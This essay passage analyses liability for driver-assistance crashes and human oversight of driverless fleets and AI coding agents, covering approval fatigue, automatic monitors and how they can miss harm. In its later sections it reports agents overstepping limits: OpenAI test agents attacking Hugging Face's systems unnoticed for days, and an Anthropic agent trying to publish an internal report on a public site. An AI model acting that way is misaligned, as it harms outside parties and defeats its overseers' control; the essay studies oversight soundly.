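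Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. If a court divided fault as the jury did in *Benavides*, such a driver would get nothing in most American states, because most states bar a claim once the injured person's share of the fault passes a threshold, usually about half. Courts otherwise reduce the damages by that share.

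Suppose McGee had suffered $10 million of harm. He could collect 33%, or $3.3 million, from Tesla in a state without a threshold, but nothing in a state with one, because his share of the fault was 67%. If the jury had put his share at 49%, he would have collected $5.1 million in either state. Florida had no threshold when he crashed, but it adopted one in 2023 for most negligence claims, including claims about defective products.

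The same defect can therefore cost a manufacturer $42.57 million in compensation if the car hits bystanders and nothing if it kills its inattentive owner. This gives the manufacturer less reason to protect its customers from inattention it can foresee, though it may be fair to a driver who chose to reach for his phone. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash decided that Tesla bore no blame, in a case where the driver had been drinking.

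### When the law stops calling him the driver

For cars that need no monitoring, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility for the driving from the person in the driving seat to a company. While an authorised car is driving itself, that person is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how it drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. The company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator instead. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and respond to a transition demand, the Act's term for a takeover request. If he ignores it, he loses the immunity when the time to respond runs out. He also remains responsible for duties unrelated to driving, such as insuring the car.

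The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed this arrangement in their 2022 joint report on automated vehicles. They did not want the user-in-charge to have to monitor the road, because people find it harder to watch a task passively than to take part in it. They also thought that a car that depended on such monitoring should not count as self-driving. The Act writes this view into its definition, under which a vehicle does not travel autonomously if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene at once. A driver using Autopilot or BlueCruise therefore gets no immunity.

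This prevents a manufacturer from telling drivers they can relax and later blaming them for not watching. It also makes that claim harder to justify, because the car has to be safe enough without the driver's attention. The Act restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car drives itself. The government has said it aims to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

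A separate 2018 law governs compensation in Britain. If an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The victims can include the person in the driving seat. If the car hits a wall while he is reading, and he was allowed to read at the time, he can claim without first proving a defect. He cannot claim if the crash was entirely due to his negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate.

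German law still treats the user of a Level 3 system as the driver but requires less of him. Since 2017, the Road Traffic Act has let him turn his attention away from traffic while the system drives, provided he stays ready to respond. He must take over without delay if the system asks him to, or if obvious circumstances show that it can no longer work as intended. A driver who sleeps through a takeover request has broken this duty, but one who is reading when the car fails without warning may have done nothing wrong.

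In Germany, a crash victim can be paid before this is resolved, because the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable without fault and the keeper's insurer pays. The driver is also liable unless he can show that he was not at fault. When automated driving caused the harm, the law raises the limit on the keeper's no-fault liability for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million. It also requires the car to record when control passes between driver and system. But an injured driver normally cannot claim under the keeper's no-fault liability, so he may need to bring a product-liability claim or rely on his own accident insurance.

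### Promises to pay

A manufacturer can also offer to take on liability. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from its automated parking for owners in China. After a crash, an owner can claim from BYD's after-sales service instead of their insurer, so the claim does not raise their premium. Volvo's chief executive had made a broader promise in 2015, saying the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, though Volvo had no such car on sale at the time.

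Both promises have limits. BYD's covers parking but not driver assistance on the road, and because parking happens at low speed, most claims will be for dents. A company can pay an owner's bill, but the owner still faces any criminal sentence or points on his licence. Owners also need to know whether a promise still holds if they ignored a warning, missed an update or took over just before the impact. If a promise ends when the system disengages, a system that switches off shortly before a crash, as Autopilot did in Key Largo, could leave the driver liable for a situation he did not create.

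A buyer can learn something about rare failures from a company's promise to pay for them that he can't learn from his own accident-free trips, because a company that bears the cost of failures has a reason to estimate the failure rate accurately. The promise is weak evidence when it covers only inexpensive accidents.

### What Europe will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing and medicine. It requires providers to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

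Together these duties cover three parts of effective command: authority, information and ability. Neither article expressly guarantees the overseer enough time, so an employer could formally comply and still give a doctor two minutes for each scan. Article 14 also does not establish who compensates a patient. An authority can fine a company for breaking the article, but the patient needs a claim under other law.

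The EU had meant Article 14 to apply from August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems listed by their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The article mostly doesn't apply directly to cars, because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval rules.

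The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes several changes that would help people in the Benavides family's position.

| Problem for the injured person | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| The fault is in software | Software, including AI, is a product |
| An update made the car worse | The manufacturer can be liable for updates under its control |
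| The company holds the data | A court can order it to disclose relevant evidence |
| The system is too complex to explain | A court can presume a defect or its causal link in some cases |

The injured person must first show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the manufacturer may rebut the resulting presumption. Still, these rules make the manufacturer bear some of the difficulty of explaining its machine.

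Europe has long had a rule that when a product defect and a third person's carelessness together cause harm, the manufacturer owes the victim the full amount and can try to recover part of it from that person. On the jury's findings, Benavides's parents and Angulo could have claimed the whole $129 million in compensation from Tesla, though a European court would almost certainly have set a much lower figure. A driver's own fault can still reduce or defeat his claim. European law would be better for a bystander than Florida's, but it would not necessarily help McGee.

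### Doctors who disagree with the machine

A doctor who signs off on an AI system's advice is usually judged by whether a reasonable doctor would have done the same. But jurors may use the advice itself to decide what was reasonable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where an AI system had recommended a drug dose and the patient came to harm. The recommended dose was either standard or unusual, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice.

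Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the AI's advice when it recommended standard care. But when it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not clearly protect the doctor in the same way. This is worrying if we want doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) described to participants a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and 73% did when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, about 50% sided with the patient, which was not reliably different from the result without AI. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled it.

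They were right to be more lenient. If ten of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags nine of those ten and 10% of the healthy scans, it raises 108 flags, 99 of them false. A radiologist who rejects a flag is therefore usually right, but a jury sees only a case in which he was wrong. A radiologist who fears such a case may accept flags he would otherwise reject and send healthy patients for more tests.

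These participants read short descriptions alone, while real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. The experiments also measure what people think of doctors who have already made a mistake, so they cannot show how doctors respond to the threat of liability. They do suggest that a hospital should record the AI's error rate and the doctor's reasons, since both may matter more in court than the fact that the doctor disagreed with it.

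### Does liability change acceptance?

People say they care about liability. *Public opinion on automated driving* (Kyriakidis, Happee and de Winter, 2015) surveyed 5,000 people in 109 countries and found that they worried most about software hacking and misuse, but were also concerned about legal issues and safety. People who report these concerns may still buy an automated car.

McGee bought the most advanced package available to help with a 100-mile drive, and he accepted that he was responsible for the car. His case alone is weak evidence, but sales of Level 2 systems suggest that many people will accept liability if the system is useful and cheap enough.

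The German market offers a rough comparison. Level 3 gave drivers a better legal defence if the car failed while they were looking away. This protection should have helped sales if drivers valued it highly, but demand was weak. The high price and narrow conditions of use may have outweighed the protection, and drivers may not have known about it.

Liability has a clearer influence on what companies offer, since it was among the carmakers' reasons for withdrawing from Level 3. Buyers therefore have fewer kinds of car to choose from, and higher sales of Level 2 reflect the liability manufacturers are willing to accept as much as what drivers want.

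A carmaker could measure the effect on drivers directly by offering the same parking system to two randomly chosen groups of owners, promising only one group that it will pay for any damage, and comparing how often each group uses the system. Parking suits this test because mistakes do little damage. With a Level 2 system on a motorway, the promise might also make owners less careful when they still have to watch the road.

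## People on standby for AI agents and remote fleets

A driver supervises one car, but a company that runs driverless taxis or AI agents usually wants each person to supervise many of them. These supervisors have to divide their attention as well as maintain it.

### How many machines one person can look after

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), used the word "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can run at once. In plain terms, their formula is

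machines per person = unattended time / attention time + 1.

Unattended time is how long a machine works acceptably on its own. Attention time is how long a person then needs to get it going again, including working out what has happened. If each delivery robot runs for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, one operator can handle at most 27/3 + 1 = 10 robots. While the operator helps one, the other nine keep working, and the operator finishes with the tenth just as the first needs help again.

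That schedule works only if the robots ask for help in turn. Real requests come at irregular times, so two robots sometimes need the operator at once and one of them has to wait. At other times nobody needs him, and he can't save those idle minutes for later. If both times vary randomly around their averages (with exponential distributions), a standard queueing model gives these results:

| Robots per operator | Average wait for help | Share of time the operator is busy |
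|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 minutes | 48% |
| 7 | 2.9 minutes | 64% |
| 10 | 6.1 minutes | 83% |

At the theoretical limit of ten robots per operator, a robot waits about twice as long as the help itself takes, even though the operator is idle for a sixth of the shift. If ten operators share 50 robots, the average wait drops below one second, because the ten are hardly ever all busy at once.

Sharing standby staff among machines helps much less when all the machines run into trouble for the same reason. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. Waymo said that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and that the delays added to the congestion.

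### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

When a Waymo car sends a question, such as whether a lane is closed, a remote assistant advises it, but the car does the driving. In February 2026 the company told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. By the fan-out formula, one person can handle 43 cars only if each needs help no more than about 2.3% of the time, or 1.4 minutes an hour. Some of the cars will have been parked or charging, so the real load per assistant was probably lighter.

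Waymo put the typical delay in its connection at about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. These figures exclude the time a person needs to look at the scene and decide. Cruise, a rival that General Motors has since closed, told CNBC in 2023 that its cars received help for 2% to 4% of their driving time, that one assistant covered 15 to 20 cars, and that assistants answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds. If cars need help 3% of the time, one assistant can in theory cover at most 33. Cruise assigned roughly half that many, which is about what quick answers require. Both companies' figures are self-reported.

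A three-second response is fast enough for a car waiting at a blocked lane, but much too slow when a child runs into the road. The assistant can have effective command over decisions the car refers to him, because it can stand still until he answers, but he has no command over the rest of the driving, which a Level 4 car is supposed to handle safely without him. Passengers who feel better because a person is "supervising remotely" may not realise this. With 43 cars to each assistant, nobody is watching a given car for most of its journey.

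### Approving an agent's actions

A person supervising an AI agent can approve each action in advance, leave most approvals to an automatic check, interrupt the agent while it works, or review the finished result. Much of the published data on how people combine these methods comes from Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code and has a commercial interest in the results.

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions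 began with the prompts switched off.

Users approved 97% of the prompts they did see. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting a task. Users can see from a plan what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas they have to guess the purpose of a single command. They may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

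Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that the check missed.

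Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation for this drop, which resembles the decline in Mackworth's clock test. The late results may also come from less careful testers, because people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

The testers had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs. An engineer whose own company's database was at risk would probably refuse more than 13.6% of the commands. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it did not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. Still, these commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a reviewer who misses six out of seven of them is only nominally in command.

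Anthropic's data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own approval mode. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow this advice do their riskiest work with manual approval, which would make it look more dangerous even if it reduced harm.

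In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. An automated check lets most actions through and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row the manual approval prompts return. This puts the user in much the same position as a Level 3 driver, on standby to step in when asked but not asked when the system fails to recognise a danger.

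### What experienced users do differently

Before the default changed, people had already been moving away from approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops), and much more experienced users did so in around 9%.

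Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still supervise, but they do it by letting the agent work and interrupting when something goes wrong. A person has to follow the work at least loosely to interrupt it, so this is some evidence against plain complacency. The change would also be sensible, because a user who knows where the agent tends to fail can focus there instead of on repeated requests to list the files in a folder.

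But people mostly interrupt for reasons that have little to do with preventing harm. In Anthropic's classification, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7% of interruptions, the user already had enough help. A user who interrupts often to get the work done well and quickly can still overlook a command that exposes customers' data.

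The groups also differ in more than experience. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. They liked the product enough to keep using it and may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention, and that the original settings pushed beginners towards approving each action manually. The rise in automatic approval may partly reflect people changing a setting they never liked.

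Data from Anthropic's other customers are less reassuring. When companies built their own agents on its models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical. But ideally people would be more involved in these tasks, where agents are most likely to go wrong. Claude classified the actions, and it tended to count human involvement where there was none.

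Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The experiment with the testers supports this, since detection was only 5% late in a session, when people were mostly clicking approve without checking. But this doesn't show that people who stop approving each action are watching instead. Anthropic could find out by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the sessions of consenting users, then comparing how many of these actions beginners and experienced users stop under each method of oversight.

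### Fewer actions, better chosen

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are harmful. A supervisor who hurriedly reviews all of them might catch 30% of the harmful ones. If he reviews only 50, he can spend 20 times as long on each and might catch 90% of the harmful ones he sees, but his overall success depends on how many of the five are among those 50.

| What he reviews | Harmful actions among them | Caught on average | Let through on average |
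|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 50, well selected | 4 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 50, badly selected | 1 | 0.9 | 4.1 |

Selective review is better here as long as the 50 actions he reviews include at least two of the five harmful ones. If he picked the 50 at random, they would include only 0.25 harmful actions on average, and he would let nearly 4.8 through. But if he caught only 13.6% of harmful actions when reviewing everything, as the testers did, he would catch only 0.7 of the five, and even the bad selection in the table would be an improvement.

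The agent's own risk assessment is a poor basis for selecting which actions a person reviews, because an agent that has misunderstood its task is likely to misjudge the risk as well. Fixed rules can select payments, deletions, publications and changes to access rights. Reviewing a random sample of the other actions gives some idea of what the rules miss, though the sample has to be large if harmful actions are rare.

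### When people can't keep up with the output

The fan-out formula suggests that one person can run more agents as each works longer without help. That is true for driverless taxis, because the remote assistant doesn't have to inspect the miles driven between requests. But an agent that works alone for longer usually leaves more to check. If an agent writes code for 45 minutes and a proper review takes 15, one person can manage four such agents. If a better agent produces three times as much in the same 45 minutes and review time grows in proportion, that person can manage only two, and can manage more only by reviewing less carefully.

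*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues can review before it is added. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

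The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. Scaled to 100 changes at the start, and assuming the earlier shares applied in early 2025, the figures come to roughly this:

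| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| A human wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, even though reviewers commented on more changes in total than before. Reviewers also didn't approve AI's work more readily than their colleagues' work. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those written by AI drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion.

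Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of changes that engineers later reversed declined slightly, and code authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little, or the automatic reviewers were a decent substitute. But these measures miss security holes and code that nobody will understand in two years. He and colleagues also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not cap spending, and they regard its gain in output as an upper bound.

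Open-source projects show a similar pattern among the people who automate the most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically only 8 percentage points lower. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% for those contributors in early 2024, before agents were in common use, so part of the difference comes from who they are.

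### Thirty thousand agents at once

The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises measurements that Anthropic published in September 2026 of how far it had automated its research. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. On the company's most-used internal platform, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August. If each person could handle ten agents (a fan-out of ten), supervising them all would take 3,000 people on duty day and night.

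Anthropic relies on automatic monitors instead. One examines every action before it happens, usually within seconds. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second checks the records afterwards and flags one or two in every 1,000 for more automatic review, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Human reviewers see about 50 of the most serious cases each week, out of more than 200 million decisions.

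Besides those reviewers, the employees who set the agents to work provide some human oversight, because they see some of the results. Fifty cases are few enough for people to study properly. If each took two hours, three full-time reviewers could do the work. But this is the same selective review as in the example, on an enormous scale, and its value depends almost entirely on whether the monitors pick the right cases. The low blocking rate doesn't show whether they do, because a monitor that missed most harmful actions would also block very few.

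OpenAI's experience shows how late a company can learn what its agents have done. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in one of its security tests attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It later paused some of its training, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI had the right to stop its agents, its staff presumably knew how, and the attack lasted long enough for someone to act, but its command was nominal because it did not know what the agents were doing.

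### What carries over from cars

Complacency is the earlier finding that applies best here. People asked to approve actions that are nearly always harmless learn to click, much as drivers learned to nudge the wheel when Autopilot reminded them. Automation bias should apply too, since an agent often explains its own proposal in fluent, confident language.

Loss of skill probably happens here too, though more slowly. An engineer who no longer writes code may gradually lose the ability to judge it, as Bainbridge's plant operators lost their skills, and the Polish colonoscopy results hint that this can happen to experts. None of the figures on agents test this directly. In the study by He and colleagues, the gain in output was about as large for senior engineers as for juniors, but those seniors had learned their trade before the agents arrived.

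The wrong person can also get the blame. If an engineer clicks "approve" on a script that deletes a customer's records, the log will contain his name and the time, but may not show that this was his 80th prompt of the morning or that his employer had doubled his workload. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that when an agent approves a change instead, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has decided in advance who is, whereas a colleague who signs one off can be questioned and disciplined. His argument is conceptual, but it applies to a company where automatic reviewers examine more changes than people do.

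An agent can usually wait for its supervisor, whereas a car keeps moving while its driver responds. An agent asking for approval to delete a database can leave the request open overnight with no consequence except delay. Its supervisor doesn't need fast reactions, provided the agent stops at the right moment. If it doesn't stop, it may take thousands of actions before anyone looks, which makes its speed a greater problem than a car's.

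People can also undo much of what an agent does, whereas a driver can't undo a collision. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But 0.8% of a billion actions would be eight million, and even a reversible mistake has to be noticed before anyone can undo it. An agent may also turn a harmless job into an irreversible one. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public site instead, but the automatic check stopped it.

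Agents are harder to supervise when they do many kinds of work. A driver watches a car do something he can do himself, but an agent may write a contract in the morning and reconfigure a server in the afternoon, and its supervisor may be able to judge only the contract. Software work is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the code before they use it. In medicine or law, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so Anthropic's data on programmers may not apply there.

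### What effective standby would require

For a person on standby for an AI agent, effective command comes down to six conditions:

1. The agent stops and waits before it does anything that nobody can undo or that falls outside its task, and the supervisor's silence never counts as approval.
2. The supervisor can see what the agent is trying to achieve and what it has actually changed, from evidence other than the agent's own report.
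3. He could judge the work without the agent's help, and he does enough of it himself to stay able to.
4. He can refuse or stop the agent as easily as he can approve, and nobody penalises him for the delay.
5. He has few enough agents to examine each request properly, even when many need him at once.
6. His employer tests him with planted errors and knows how many he catches.

Designers can do most about the first two. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Someone who asks an agent to postpone a briefing by a day can mark the flight booking as something it must not change. A separate system then checks the screen for changes, and the interface labels each action as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", which means a further step can make up for it. In an experiment with 37 people, the interface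 increased their trust and their sense that they could recover from mistakes. Everyone watched recordings with the same outcomes, so the result concerns how much control people felt. Drivers and drone supervisors have felt more control than they had, so the interface still needs a test in which people have to find and repair real errors.

The third and fifth conditions require people to do some of the work that the agent was meant to save them. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 18 interviews with senior practitioners, proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an organisation should match an agent's authority to the oversight, record-keeping and skills it has available, to avoid both the danger of too much authority and the pointless friction of too little. One interviewee, in a national government ministry, said that 94%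 of the staff used generative AI daily while the ministry was still writing its policies on it.

The law does little about the fifth condition, since Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not expressly guarantee the supervisor enough time. An employer can easily add agents to a supervisor's workload one at a time, and each addition will look harmless until several agents need attention in the same minute.

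No one could meet these conditions for each of 30,000 agents. A manager can meet them for fewer decisions, such as which systems the agents may touch, which actions the monitor always holds for a person to review, and how many planted errors the monitor must catch before the company relies on it. She can take weeks over them, consult people who understand the systems, and reverse a choice that turns out badly. If an agent then does harm that a better rule would have prevented, she is more responsible than the engineer who clicked through the prompts.
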